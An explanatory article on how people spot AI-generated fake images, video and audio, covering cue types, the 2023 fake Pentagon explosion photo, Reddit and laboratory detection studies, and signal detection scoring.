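# How people will spot fake images, video and audio when the content is plausible

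## The kinds of cue that give a fake away

Synthetic media are images, video and audio that software, now mostly artificial intelligence, has generated or altered. Some are fakes, meaning that somebody passes them off as recordings of real events. A cue is anything people use to judge whether a recording is fake, whether they see it, hear it, remember it or look it up. Popular guides focus on technical flaws, such as a hand with six fingers, but people also reject fakes because the scene, the statement or the source makes no sense. Researchers disagree about how much people rely on that kind of common sense, and nobody knows how much it will still help once fakes look flawless and show plausible events.

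A picture from the morning of Monday, May 22, 2023 gave viewers nearly every kind of cue at once. It showed black smoke rising beside a large, official-looking building, and the accounts that posted it said there had been an explosion near the Pentagon, the US military headquarters. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023), it first appeared on Facebook and then spread on Twitter through accounts that reach millions, including the Russian state-controlled network RT and the financial site ZeroHedge. Just past 10 a.m. the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares, was down about 0.3%. It recovered after the county fire department tweeted, just before 10:30, that there had been no explosion. Kertscher, writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, says local authorities took less than 20 minutes to refute the story. Experts thought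 an AI image generator had probably made the picture, but its origin stayed unclear.

Nothing about the scene was absurd. Buildings do explode, and terrorists had attacked the Pentagon before. Still, a careful viewer had quite a lot to go on:

- Artifacts, meaning technical flaws that the generator leaves behind. Hany Farid, who works on digital forensics at Berkeley, listed several for Marcelo (2023), in *Fake Image of Pentagon Explosion Briefly Sends Jitters Through Stock Market*, an Associated Press fact check. Grass and concrete faded into each other, and a black pole stuck out of the sidewalk while also belonging to the fence.
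- Implausibility cues, meaning reasons to doubt that lie in what the recording shows or says. Here there was one for people who knew the building. The windows didn't match photographs of the Pentagon, and the building was rectangular.
- Source cues, meaning the information around the recording: the account, the outlet, a platform label, the comments. The Facebook account had also posted material related to the QAnon conspiracy theory. On Twitter the source cue pointed the wrong way. Many of the accounts had blue checks, which had once meant that Twitter had verified the owner. As Michigan Public's *Fake viral images of an explosion at the Pentagon* (2023) explains, by then anyone could buy one, and an account impersonating Bloomberg News had done so.
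- Corroboration, meaning whether other people, cameras or institutions report the same thing. Nick Waters of the investigations group Bellingcat pointed out on Twitter that there were no other images or videos and no first-hand witnesses. Then the fire department and the Pentagon's own police denied the story outright.
- Provenance, meaning evidence of where the file came from, such as the original upload, signed metadata or a watermark. Here the trail led back to the Facebook post and stopped.

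A viewer can find artifacts and implausibilities by examining the picture. The other cues on the list require checking its context or other sources, which takes more effort but catches things that examining the picture can't, such as a false caption on a genuine photograph, which has no artifacts. The University at Buffalo's *AI is intensifying a 'collapse' of trust online, experts say* (2026) quotes the deepfake researcher Siwei Lyu, who says that often nothing is wrong with the media itself and the trouble is the context or the person who posted it.

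### Implausibility, and how it differs from a flaw

Researchers draw the line between an artifact and an implausibility in different places. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) sorts flaws in AI pictures of people into five groups. Extra fingers are "anatomical implausibilities", waxy skin is a "stylistic artifact", slack guitar strings are a "functional implausibility", diverging shadows are "violations of physics", and bathing suits at a funeral are a "sociocultural implausibility". *AI-Generated Images* (2026) separates pictures that context gives away, such as those with floating objects, from pictures that only visual artifacts give away.

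One way to tell an artifact from an implausibility is to imagine a better generator drawing the same scene. If the reason for doubt disappears, as when a hand gets its five fingers or the shadows line up, it was an artifact, whatever the taxonomy calls it. Most of the examples in *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (2024), a picture guide, are artifacts by this test, including a wristwatch that emerges from the arm, a racket with a detached handle and a toothbrush with extra bristles. The mourners in bathing suits would still look wrong, because the fault lies in what somebody asked the generator to show. Artifacts will therefore disappear as the tools improve, without any effort from the forger. To remove an implausibility, the forger has to pick a more believable story, which takes some judgment but no engineering.

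What survives the redrawing comes in roughly five sorts.

The simplest cue is an anachronism, something in the scene that doesn't belong to its date, such as a wristwatch on a medieval monk. Another is a physical impossibility, an event that couldn't happen however realistic it looks, such as a man holding a car over his head with one hand.

Social oddity is a much weaker cue, and a risky reason to call anything fake, because real people do odd things all the time. Kamali and colleagues' examples include a selfie with a bear, two Japanese businessmen hugging in a professional setting, and Ukrainian servicemen in white shirts and hats that aren't usually part of the uniform. The image of Pope Francis in what appeared to be a designer puffer jacket, which went viral in March 2023, was strange, but a pope could wear such a jacket.

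Out-of-character speech is the cue that matters most in politics. Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025), in *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?*, built deepfakes (AI-made videos of a real person) of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House. In some, she attacks her own party or praises the Republicans. In another, she says the two parties should come closer together, which resembles things she has actually said. A viewer who knows Pelosi's record has an obvious reason to doubt the attack on the Democrats, but not the appeal for unity.

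The last cue is the thought that "this would be all over the news". Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, sorts the arguments that members of r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum for judging suspicious media, give for their verdicts. One category is reasoning about whether the scenario is plausible, and Elmas's example is a commenter who asks why there is no other footage if the event would be major news. The commenter is guessing that other footage ought to exist, whereas corroboration involves looking for it. The guess is stronger for bigger events, since a blast at the Pentagon should leave hundreds of videos and a dented car none.

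All five depend on what the viewer already knows. Someone who had never seen the Pentagon, for example, had no reason to doubt an image that showed it as rectangular. Elmas has separate categories for commenters who invoke their own expertise (a nurse who says the vital signs on a monitor are wrong, a horse owner who says horses don't move like that) and for those who invoke knowledge of AI tools. Such knowledge is probably best thought of as what lets a person notice an artifact or an implausibility.

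In *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection* (2022), Timothy Levine, a communication scholar who studies lying, does not call plausibility a cue. He reserves that word for behaviour one can count, like averted eyes or speech errors. For Levine, plausibility belongs to the meaning of a message, and it changes as the judge learns more. His example is an article reporting that people told lies from truths with 36% accuracy. An outsider would see only a bad score, but Levine is suspicious because the figure is three standard deviations below the average of past studies and few known mechanisms could produce it. The broader use of "cue" is handier for comparing kinds of evidence, but Levine is right that plausibility depends on what the judge knows, so the same fake can seem absurd to one viewer and unremarkable to another.

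### Why doubt needs a trigger

The Pentagon picture moved the market despite all these reasons to doubt it. Automated trading may be part of the explanation, since one market commentator told Marcelo that it acts on headlines within milliseconds. But people also shared the picture, as a well-known theory predicts they would.

Levine's truth-default theory holds that people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion. Without a trigger, they don't even consider that the message might be false. He used to see this as lazy thinking but now thinks it is adaptive, because most people are honest most of the time, communication would break down without trust, and checking every bit of incoming information would be "an unthinkable burden" (*When to believe lies*). The drawback is that people occasionally believe a lie. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025)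 cites earlier work reporting that people check truth unprompted less than 10% of the time in everyday interaction. Levine's *Automated Trust* (2026) applies the theory to AI and misinformation and reaches the same conclusion.

A legal brief on the California Courts website quotes a list of triggers that Levine published in 2017: a known motive to lie, a suspicious manner, a statement the listener already knows to be false, and a warning from a third party. These apply fairly well to recordings. A known motive is a source cue, a statement known to be false is an implausibility, and the fire department's tweet was a third-party warning.

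Being asked whether something is fake also triggers suspicion. Levine's commentary *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* argues that asking people about honesty puts deception in their minds, and that without this prompting their accuracy at catching lies in real time approaches zero. So a quiz that asks "real or AI?" measures how well people spot fakes when alerted, not how well they do while scrolling through a feed.

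The adaptive lie detector account, a rival to Levine's truth-default theory, holds that people weigh whatever information they have in a roughly Bayesian way. In *Lie–truth judgments*, Levine and Street find that the two theories agree on much of what people will do. Their predictions might differ if fakes became common. A Bayesian viewer would presumably grow more doubtful of everything as the share of fakes rose, while a truth-default viewer would keep believing until something, perhaps a news story about AI, made them suspicious.

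People may also trust pictures and video more because of the medium itself. *The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008), an account of how features of a technology affect what people believe, describes a "realism heuristic", a rule of thumb, applied without much thought, that what we can see deserves more trust than what we only read about. Sundar connects it to the general belief that pictures cannot lie. It is only a tendency, and the same chapter mentions several studies in which college-age participants rated news and educational material more favourably as text than as audio or video, perhaps because they associated print with stricter editing.

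Hameleers and colleagues expect realistic video to encourage people to accept what someone says without thinking critically about it, unless it clashes sharply with what they know about the speaker. If that is right, implausibility is both evidence that a recording is fake and the reason people look for other evidence. Waters told Bloomberg, in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times, that the shock of the rumoured explosion led to a closer look at the photo, and only then to the fence and the missing witnesses. The same fence might have gone unnoticed in a less shocking picture.

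### Hits and false alarms

A person could catch every fake by calling everything fake, so researchers measure two rates together. The hit rate is the share of fakes that the person calls fake, and the false-alarm rate is the share of real items that the person calls fake.

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla each judge the same ten pictures, five fake and five real. Anna calls four of the fakes and two of the real pictures fake. Her hit rate (the share of fakes she catches) is 80%, her false-alarm rate (the share of real pictures she calls fake) is 40%, and she gets seven pictures right. Ben calls every picture real, so both of his rates are zero and he gets five right. Carla calls every picture fake, so both of her rates are 100% and she also gets five right. Anna then reads an alarming article about deepfakes and tries again. This time she catches all five fakes but also rejects four of the real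 pictures, for a hit rate of 100%, a false-alarm rate of 80% and six right answers. She would probably feel better at spotting fakes, but she has only become more likely to call any picture fake.

A cue is useful if it increases hits (fakes called fake) by more than it increases false alarms (real items called fake), and each kind of cue fails in its own way. Relying on oddity leads people to reject real but strange events. Missing corroboration is a good reason to doubt a picture of an explosion that has been out for an hour, but a poor one in the first two minutes, when only one photograph exists even if the explosion is real. False alarms also do political harm, because politicians can more easily disown a real recording when the public readily calls real recordings fake. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend.

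An AI expert in CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image?* (2026) says that distorted fingers, unnatural eyes and similar flaws have largely disappeared, and Elmas notes that people's accuracy in controlled tests often approaches guessing as generators improve. Someone remaking the Pentagon picture today could expect a realistic fence, and could get the windows right by starting from a photograph. The forger could also choose a smaller claim, such as smoke over a warehouse on the edge of a mid-sized town. That claim would not shock anyone at Bellingcat or lead anyone to expect national coverage, and the local fire department might not hear of the picture until the next day. Viewers would have only the account that posted it, the word of anyone who lives nearby, and the file's history. How often would they get it right, and how often would they think to check?

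## Which cues people rely on today

When a researcher or a forum asks people why they judged something real or fake, they mostly mention details such as hands, textures and shadows, and less often the scene, the statement or the source. This counts against the idea that people catch fakes mainly by common sense. The main contrary evidence is an experiment in which people watched or read a politician's speech and found more cause for doubt in its content than in technical flaws. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the people in them were doing different things.

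### Reasons given on r/RealOrAI

r/RealOrAI, the Reddit forum that Elmas studied, is a good place to look for cues, because its rules oblige people to explain themselves. Members submit photos, videos, artwork or audio clips, and others say whether each one is real or AI-generated. Anyone who says "AI" has to give a reason. Submitters have to label each post either as a request for help, meaning that they don't know the answer, or as a guessing challenge, meaning that they do know and want to test the others. On a challenge, nobody may give the answer away in the comments. The submitter sends it privately to the forum's bot instead, and the bot waits 12 hours before publishing it. At the same point the bot posts a score from 0 (the commenters all think the item is real) to 1 (they all think it is AI). So the commenters argue without knowing the answer, and a researcher can still check them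 against it.

Elmas collected 7,945 posts and 288,277 comments, and analysed those from May 2025, when the bot began work, to April 2026. The analysed posts included 898 challenges. Submitters sent the bot an answer for 329 of these, and 285 of the 329 also drew enough comments for a score. If a score above 0.5 counts as a verdict of "AI", the forum got 72.3% of the 285 right. It caught 95 of the 119 fakes, a hit rate of 80%, but also called 55 of the 166 real items AI, a false-alarm rate of 33%. This is slightly better than Anna managed in the earlier example before she read the alarming article. Photographs made up 34 of the 55 false alarms.

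These figures probably don't apply to an ordinary feed. Only 37% of the challengers supplied an answer, so the sample leans towards people who were sure of the answer. The items are also harder than what most people scroll past, because obvious fakes make poor challenges and the forum removes memes and low-effort posts.

The forum grew more suspicious over the year. The odds that it would call a real item AI rose by about 16% a month (p = 0.007, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so strong a trend). In November 2025, and again in February and March 2026, the average score for real items was between 0.46 and 0.51, so commenters were almost evenly split on genuine material. The forum also got better at catching fakes at a similar rate, though the evidence for that trend is weaker (p = 0.056). The two changes roughly cancel out. Elmas describes declining accuracy in the introduction,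 but the decline is not significant in the paper's own test (p = 0.22). Members mostly became more willing to say "AI", and the data can't show why. Better generators, a different mix of submissions and habits that members pick up from one another would all produce similar numbers.

To find out which cues the members use, Elmas collected top-level comments that state a verdict and link it to a reason with a word like "because" or "since", then dropped those that weren't about the item being judged, leaving 10,745. Elmas checked AI models against 150 comments that two people had coded by hand, then used the models to sort the comments into six kinds of reasoning. A comment can contain more than one kind. In the table, kappa measures how well the two human coders agreed. It is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than by chance.

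| Kind of reasoning | What it covers | Share of comments | Share of these concluding "AI" | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual detail | A hand, shadow, texture, movement or sound | 70.5% | 58.5% | 0.60 |
| Context | Whether the scene could happen, or why anyone would make the clip | 20.7% | 57.2% | 0.31 |
| Consistency | Whether things stay the same across frames or pictures | 10.4% | 48.3% | 0.67 |
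| Knowledge of AI | What a particular tool can do, or tends to get wrong | 8.1% | 37.8% | 0.47 |
| Subject expertise | First-hand knowledge of what the item shows | 4.4% | 34.9% | 0.44 |
| Provenance | An actual look-up, such as a reverse image search | 3.9% | 31.7% | 0.76 |

Of all the comments, 53.1% concluded "AI". The writer cites something they saw or heard in seven in ten comments, and argues about whether the scene makes sense in only one in five. The table appears to be evidence against the view that people judge by context.

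But the 70.5% includes comments based on common sense about the world, not only on artifacts. Elmas's instructions to the models give "giraffes usually in pairs" as an example of a perceptual detail, although a viewer would have to know that about giraffes already. Of the perceptual comments, 22.0% are about objects and settings that don't belong, 19.1% about movement and physics, and 13.3% about behaviour, including whether an emotion is believable. Blurring, warping and similar rendering faults make up 25.6%, and anatomy 12.8%. A better generator would fix the rendering and anatomy and probably most of the physics, but someone could still ask it for a lone giraffe.

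The context figure is also the least reliable in the table. The two coders often disagreed about whether a comment was reasoning from context (kappa 0.31). Elmas had deliberately filled the test set with comments on which AI models disagreed, which lowers all six kappas, but the kappa for context was still the lowest. The models that did the final sorting found only about half of the context comments that people had marked. The true share could be well above or below 20.7%.

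The forum's rules also affect these figures. Every submission has to be something that could plausibly be real or AI-generated, which should exclude the most absurd pictures, the ones context would give away at once. Members must explain an "AI" verdict, which presumably favours reasons they can point to. The ban on spoilers discourages look-ups on challenges, because a link to the original post would reveal the answer. Elmas thinks members may also regard looking something up as outside the spirit of the game, and so treats the 3.9% for provenance as a lower bound on what they could do. That seems fair, but it can't fully explain the low figure, because challenges made up only about one in eight posts in the period. Effort probably matters too, since tracing a video takes longer than writing that the hands look wrong.

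The second-to-last column shows that people who claim first-hand expertise, or who know something specific about AI tools, conclude "AI" much less often than the average commenter. They seem to comment mainly to defend real things that others find odd. Elmas reports the verdicts that each kind of reasoning led to but not how often they were right, so the table can't prove that these commenters are better judges. Still, the forum wrongly rejects a third of its real items, so people who often defend items as real are likely to be useful.

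### From single comments to a verdict

Individual commenters who gave a reason were right 66% of the time. Pooling their judgments helped only when four or more people gave reasons. The verdict was right on 65% of posts where one person gave a reason, and on 65% where two people did and agreed. The majority was right on 45% of posts where three people gave reasons and on 85% where four or more did.

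The drop at three may be partly luck, since it comes from 20 posts. Each commenter also leans a little towards "AI", which probably contributes, because two out of three can easily be wrong together. Of the 11 posts that such majorities got wrong, nine were real items that they called AI. The 85% is no more certain, because it comes from 23 correct answers on 27 posts, and a sample that small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about two-thirds to over 90%. Commenters also read one another before they write, so four reasons are not independent.

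In February 2026 the bot began adding a short written summary of each thread's arguments, and Elmas sorted 821 of these summaries in the same way as the comments. Provenance appears in 20.6% of them, five times its share among single comments. Elmas attributes this to one member finding the original, which settles the matter for everyone. Some increase is expected because a summary draws on a whole thread, which gives every cue more chances to appear. But that should have raised the shares of the more common cues too, and they hardly changed. Context went from 20.7% to 22.7%, and perceptual detail fell slightly, to 68.8%. So look-ups seem to count for more in a discussion than their rarity among comments would imply. Elmas points out that a confident but false claim to have found the source could take over a thread in the same way.

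Of the single comments that use context reasoning, 57.2% conclude "AI", slightly above the average, but only 30.1% of the summaries that use it do. Elmas interprets this as a kind of filtering. Remarks such as "who would film this for real?" are easy to make about almost anything, and they cancel out across a thread. The context arguments that reach the summary tend to explain something, by naming the place, identifying the person or describing the mechanism behind an odd effect, and these support the verdict "real". If this is right, knowing about the world helps people recognise genuine recordings more than it helps them expose fakes, almost the reverse of the popular idea.

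It may not be right, however. A verdict of "AI" is less common in the summaries overall (44.7%) than in single comments (53.1%), which accounts for about eight of the 27 percentage points. A language model writes the bot's summaries, and it may be more likely to report a positive identification than a vague doubt. The coders also agreed least on this category. In addition, 774 of the 821 summaries belong to requests for help, where the submitters did not know the true answer, so Elmas could not check whether the verdicts that survived were correct. The reversal suggests an interesting hypothesis about how discussion works, and someone should test it on posts with known answers.

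### Other people on the lookout

People outside Reddit who know they are looking for fakes give broadly similar reasons. For the survey in *AI-Generated Images*, the Austrian Institute of Technology showed a total of 52 AI-made pictures to 100 people aged 18 to 50. Respondents clicked on one or two spots that seemed to reveal AI and wrote down why. The instructions let them choose any kind of clue, from textures to things that seemed out of place in the scene.

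The researchers sorted the written answers into 12 types in two families. Five types concern visual quality: lighting and perspective, shapes that stop or change colour, poor texture or detail, unnaturally blurred backgrounds, and objects that melt into each other. The other seven concern the realism of the content, but they include artifacts such as bad anatomy and illegible writing, which a better generator gets right. Only two of the seven, unusual content and famous people behaving unlike themselves, are clearly matters of common sense.

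The survey results don't include a count of each type of answer, so they show that people use both kinds of reason but not how often. The clicks give some indication, as respondents selected a person in the picture 69.7% of the time, and faces and hands made up 62.3% of everything they selected. When the picture showed somebody famous, respondents focused more on the face. Because every picture was fake, the survey also can't show which of these reasons would have led people to reject real photographs.

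Some popular cues are little help in spotting fakes. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reanalyses data from a study in which people judged portraits and then ticked the cues they had relied on. They most often ticked a painting-like look (68.6%) and texture (65.3%). Of the nine visual cues listed, only texture was associated with better scores, by 3.8 percentage points after controlling for age, sex and device. A painting-like look made no clear difference, and people who said they had relied on the eyes or garbled text did slightly worse than the rest. Portraits offer few contextual clues because their subject matter is ordinary, so a study like this was bound to find people relying on surface appearance.

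People can rely more on common sense when judging photographs of objects. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested 136 adults without forensic training on the kinds of pictures people submit in small claims, such as a dented car, a torn shirt or a receipt. The researchers told participants that some images might be AI-generated. Participants wrote 1,574 explanations, nearly all in Chinese, which a language model sorted. Roughly one in five appealed to intuition, such as "looks real, but feels off". A similar share drew on everyday experience, such as having seen the same damage while doing laundry, or wondering "what drink costs that much?"

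One synthetic picture showed burnt toast on a plate beside freshly diced tomatoes. It looked photorealistic, and all four AI models that took the same test called it real with high confidence. A human participant rejected it because nobody would serve inedible toast with good tomatoes. This is a strong example of an implausibility cue, and spotting it took only everyday knowledge of food.

The same participants called 51.3% of the real receipts synthetic. In their written reasons for those mistakes, they cited creases that don't join up, a warped outline and crooked text, which is how thermal paper looks after a day in a pocket. Tan and colleagues conclude that the participants were seeing too much. Telling them to look more closely at the text wouldn't have helped, since they were already doing so.

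The way people watch a video changes along with what they say about it. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, tracked the eyes of 40 adults as they watched five-second clips of subjects such as liquids, animals and sport, with no recognisable people. Half the clips were real, and Google's Veo 3.1 generated the other half to match. In the first part, participants watched 20 clips and described each in a sentence. In the second, they watched 20 more, said whether each was AI-generated and, if so, named the visual elements that gave it away. They judged 66.4% of these clips correctly, and their errors split almost evenly between missed fakes and rejected real clips.

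When watching the AI-made clips, people who were looking for fakes spent less time on each spot and moved their eyes further between spots than people who were just watching. In one clip, a burning stick pops a balloon. People who were just watching mostly looked at the balloon and then at the remains on the table. People looking for fakes looked more at the apparatus holding the stick, where a single stick turns into two. Both groups could have seen the error, but those following the story had little reason to look at it.

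In a study by Shi and colleagues, where people looked varied with whether they judged a clip real, but hardly at all with whether it was real. They made more fixations on an AI clip when they ended up judging it real, as if they had kept searching until they gave up. In one clip, a tennis ball slowly changes from green to brown while an orange ball rolls past, and the viewers it fooled had spent more of their attention elsewhere. When asked about their strategy, 25 of the 40 participants said they searched for things that break the rules of the physical world, and 15 described a general feeling, for instance that everything looked too perfect.

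The description task always came first, so practice or tiredness could explain some of the difference between the two parts. The second task also told people to name visual elements, so they were almost certain to mention them. But the eye movements don't depend on what people chose to report, and they fit the idea that asking viewers about AI makes them inspect what they see more closely.

### People who are only watching

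The evidence that content matters more comes from *They would never say anything like this! Reasons to doubt political deepfakes* (2024), a study from the Amsterdam School of Communication Research. Each of the 829 participants received one version of a politician's speech, as text or as video. Some got an authentic speech, and others got a forgery that attributed a radical right-wing populist message to the politician. The researchers identified the reasons for doubt from participants' own answers rather than from a preset list of cues.

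The participants had a hard time telling the deepfake from a related authentic video. When they did have doubts, the cause was more likely to be the gap between the message and reality than any glitch they thought they saw. This out-of-character cue needs no picture, so it works on a written transcript as well as on a video.

This is the best support for the premise that people judge by context, but it shows only why people doubted when they did, and often they don't. The University of Amsterdam (2020) reported an earlier test in which a team showed 287 people a short deepfake of a Dutch politician saying potentially controversial things he had never said. The video wasn't especially good, and the team was surprised that most viewers still found it credible. Neither its flaws nor the unlikely words made most of them suspect manipulation, which is what Levine's truth-default theory would predict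 of people who haven't been warned.

Three experiments on American adults in *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) show that flaws in a video affect people who are only watching. The researchers chose content that gave viewers as little as possible to object to. An unknown presenter explains viruses against a plain background, using a politically neutral script that is unfamiliar to most people. Participants watched one version of the video, rated how accurate, authentic and believable it was from 1 to 7, and said whether they thought it had been digitally altered.

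In the first experiment (333 people), some participants saw the video with a semitransparent duplicate, or ghost, drifting over it. Credibility was 5.8 with the ghost and 6.2 without it, and 74% of those who saw the ghost thought someone had altered the video, against 14% of those who saw the clean version. The second experiment (355 people) compared a fainter ghost, an echo on the voice and a one-second delay in the sound. The share of people who suspected alteration was 63% for the ghost, 41% for the delay, 23% for the echo and 10% for the untouched video. None of the three changes significantly reduced credibility compared with the untouched video.

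The third experiment (365 people) used actual deepfakes, made by replacing the presenter's face, voice, or both with tools available in 2023. When both were replaced, 54% of people thought the video had been altered, compared with 14% for the original, and credibility fell from 6.18 to 5.64. Replacing only the face or only the voice had no significant effect on credibility. What people learned about viruses was the same in every condition.

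So an artifact can arouse suspicion in people who came to hear about measles, but the effect is modest. An animated face pasted onto a moving body, with a cloned voice, lowered ratings of the message by about half a point out of seven, and a sizeable minority noticed nothing or weren't sure. People who believed the video had been altered rated it as less credible, and this link was strongest in the deepfake experiment (a correlation of −0.40). The link held whether or not the video had been altered, so people who wrongly suspected an untouched recording also tended to trust it less. The generators were three years behind today's, and a smoother fake would presumably lower ratings by less.

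### Why the studies disagree

The disagreement most likely arises because the task determines which cues people use. Being asked "is this AI?" makes people suspicious, and they then tend to check what popular guides have taught them to check, such as hands and lettering. The questions often steer them further. The portrait checklist offered nine visual cues, Shi and colleagues asked for visual elements, and users of r/RealOrAI have to give a reason that others can inspect. Someone who is merely watching follows what the speaker says or what happens to the balloon, so they are more likely to notice a politician saying something outrageous than a small rendering fault.

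A competing explanation is that the cues people use depend on the fake itself. The portraits and the virus lecture contained nothing to disbelieve, so participants could judge only how they looked or sounded. The forum bars the silliest submissions, and the Amsterdam forgery was designed to make a real politician appear to say something extreme. If so, an alerted viewer would also have objected to the words of that deepfake, and a passive viewer would have objected to a badly drawn face, as Wegmann's participants did.

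Both explanations are probably true to some degree. The eye-tracking study is the best evidence for the first, because the same people looked at the same sort of clip differently when their task changed. The burnt toast supports the second, because the participant who rejected it was on alert and still reasoned about breakfast. Separating the two would require showing the same fakes, some believable and some not, to people who know they are taking a test and to people who don't. None of these studies does that. The Pelosi experiment by Hameleers and colleagues comes closest on believability, since it varies how far the message strays from what the politician would really say.

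The experiments also leave out nearly all source cues. Someone scrolling through a feed sees an account name, a number of likes and perhaps a hostile reply, and these probably matter, given what the blue checks did for the Pentagon picture. But Wegmann and colleagues used an unknown presenter so that reputation would not affect the results, and Tan and colleagues showed their photographs without any case file. A forum post gives only a little more information about the source, unless a member finds the original. It is a reasonable guess that people who are just watching react to both the content and the source, but the evidence here is mostly about content.

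All the studies that ask for reasons share another limitation, because people can report what they noticed but may not know what convinced them. The feeling that something is "off" comes up in one in five of Tan's explanations, and 15 of Shi's 40 viewers relied on it entirely. Someone who has that feeling first and then has to justify it will probably point to a hand or shadow, which the study will then count as a perceptual detail.

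### Anachronisms in invented old photographs

Common sense should help people spot fake historical pictures, because a smartphone in a 1950s kitchen is wrong however well a generator draws it. The 2024 guide *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* advises readers to watch for historical scenes they know to be false, such as John F. Kennedy under arrest or a homeless Albert Einstein. There is little evidence, however, on whether people notice such errors.

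Image generators do put objects in the wrong period. *Synthetic History* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić, 2025) used three of them to make 30,000 pictures of 100 everyday activities in ten different periods, and the results included headphones in the 18th century, a vacuum cleaner in the 19th and a laptop in the 1930s. But AI models searched the pictures for anachronisms, and people only checked that the method worked. When the prompts didn't specify a style, the generators made 73% to 82% of their 1910s scenes look like monochrome photographs, so a generated picture of that decade tends to look the way people expect an old photograph to look.

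Park, Lim and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing people in *AnachroBench*. They took real photographs from eight countries, dated between 1870 and 1929, and used an image generator to add one modern object to each, such as a golf cart, a jeep or a helicopter. They did this to test AI models, but for comparison, three people who had not helped build the collection also judged 40 pairs of original and altered photographs per country.

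Participants almost always saw the object when asked whether it was there (95% to 100% of pairs, depending on the country). Judging whether the scene was consistent with the stated country and period was harder. The share of pairs in which they accepted the original and rejected the altered version ranged from 67.5% for the Netherlands to 98.3% for China. When they correctly spotted the object in an altered photograph, they called the scene inconsistent 88.9% of the time and accepted it as consistent the rest of the time.

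Three people are far too few to support conclusions about the Netherlands or China. The conditions were also very favourable. Park and colleagues had kept only objects that clearly appeared or spread after 1930. The judges knew the country and the period, and they knew from the question exactly what to look for. Nobody seems to have measured how often people notice an anachronism when a fake photograph appears in their feed with a caption that may also give the wrong date.

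## How well people tell fake from real, and how to score it

People who know they are being tested, and who have only the item itself to judge, now tell fake from real correctly between about half and three-quarters of the time. They would get half right by guessing. The range is wide partly because some generators are better than others, but also because researchers choose items, ask questions and score answers differently. A score of 54% can describe people who are guessing or people who are fairly good at this, depending on what the percentage measures.

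### Recent scores

Newer generators seem to have made fakes harder to spot. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Das reports that US adults identify pictures from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the pictures come from models released since 2025. The 165 people tested in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) also scored 54%, but the researchers had picked the 120 pictures, some from Midjourney and some real, because they were hard.

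The largest set of judgements comes from an online quiz that Microsoft shared in August 2024, according to Windows Central's *Only slightly better than a coin flip*. Each player saw 15 images drawn at random from stock photo libraries and the output of various AI models. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, by Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, analysed about 287,000 answers from more than 12,500 players and found that 62% were right. TechSpot reports that some of the most convincing fakes came from generative adversarial networks, an older type of generator than those behind most current tools. Others were real photographs in which AI had replaced one part. Roca's team expected its results to overestimate how well people do today, because generators had improved since the quiz.

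*As Good as a Coin Toss*, an article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, reports a test in which 1,276 people sorted real and synthetic items in an interface that resembled a news feed. They got 51.2% right overall, with 49.4% on images, 50.7% on silent video, 53.7% on audio and 54.5% on video with sound. The fakes came from tools open to the public at the time. The article cites nothing later than 2024, so the tools are probably no newer than that.

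These two large tests gave opposite results for faces. Microsoft's players did best on images of people (65%) and worst on landscapes (59%), according to PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images from Real* (2025). In the magazine's test, participants did worst on faces (46.6%) and best on landscapes (54.7%). The magazine test's researchers suggest that we see a face as a whole and so overlook small flaws we would notice in an object. That may be true, but it can't explain Microsoft's result. The particular pictures in each test probably matter more than the subject.

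Sound helped a little. Accuracy on the same 30 clips was 55.9% with audio and 50.7% without. A fake picture with a genuine voice was harder to catch (43.4%) than a clip where both were synthetic (49%), presumably because a genuine voice has no flaws to hear. Older people did worse than younger ones, especially on anything with audio. People who said they were highly familiar with synthetic media scored 51.9%, and those who had never heard of it scored 51.1%.

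Listeners did much better in an earlier test of synthetic speech. For *Warning*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) recruited 529 people fluent in English or Mandarin. Some of them heard 20 clips one at a time, about half of them real, and said whether each was fake. The fakes came from VITS, a text-to-speech model trained separately for each language on recordings of one woman. Listeners correctly identified 73.0% of the fakes, 67.8% of the real clips and 70.35% of all clips, and did about equally well in both languages. Today's voice generators are better, so the 2023 score is more useful as an example of how to score a test than as an estimate of current ability.

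Accuracy varies even more in older studies. *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews them and reports that accuracy with synthetic faces was at chance in some studies and 60% to 65% in others, while accuracy with video ranged from 58% to 89%. An average of these figures would depend mostly on which studies it included.

### Sensitivity and bias

An accuracy score mixes how well people can tell fake from real with how ready they are to say "fake". Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that every item gives the viewer some impression of fakeness, and that the viewer says "fake" when this impression is stronger than some threshold. Fakes give a stronger impression on average, but real items sometimes look odd and fakes sometimes look fine, so the two groups overlap. The theory models the impressions from each group as a bell curve, with the same width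 for both.

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, is how far the threshold lies from the midpoint between the peaks. Both follow from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A person with a d′ of 0 can't tell fake from real. On an even mix of fakes and real items, someone with a d′ of 1 can get at most 69% of answers right, and someone with a d′ of 2 at most 84%. A person with a negative c leans towards answering "fake", and one with a positive c towards "real".

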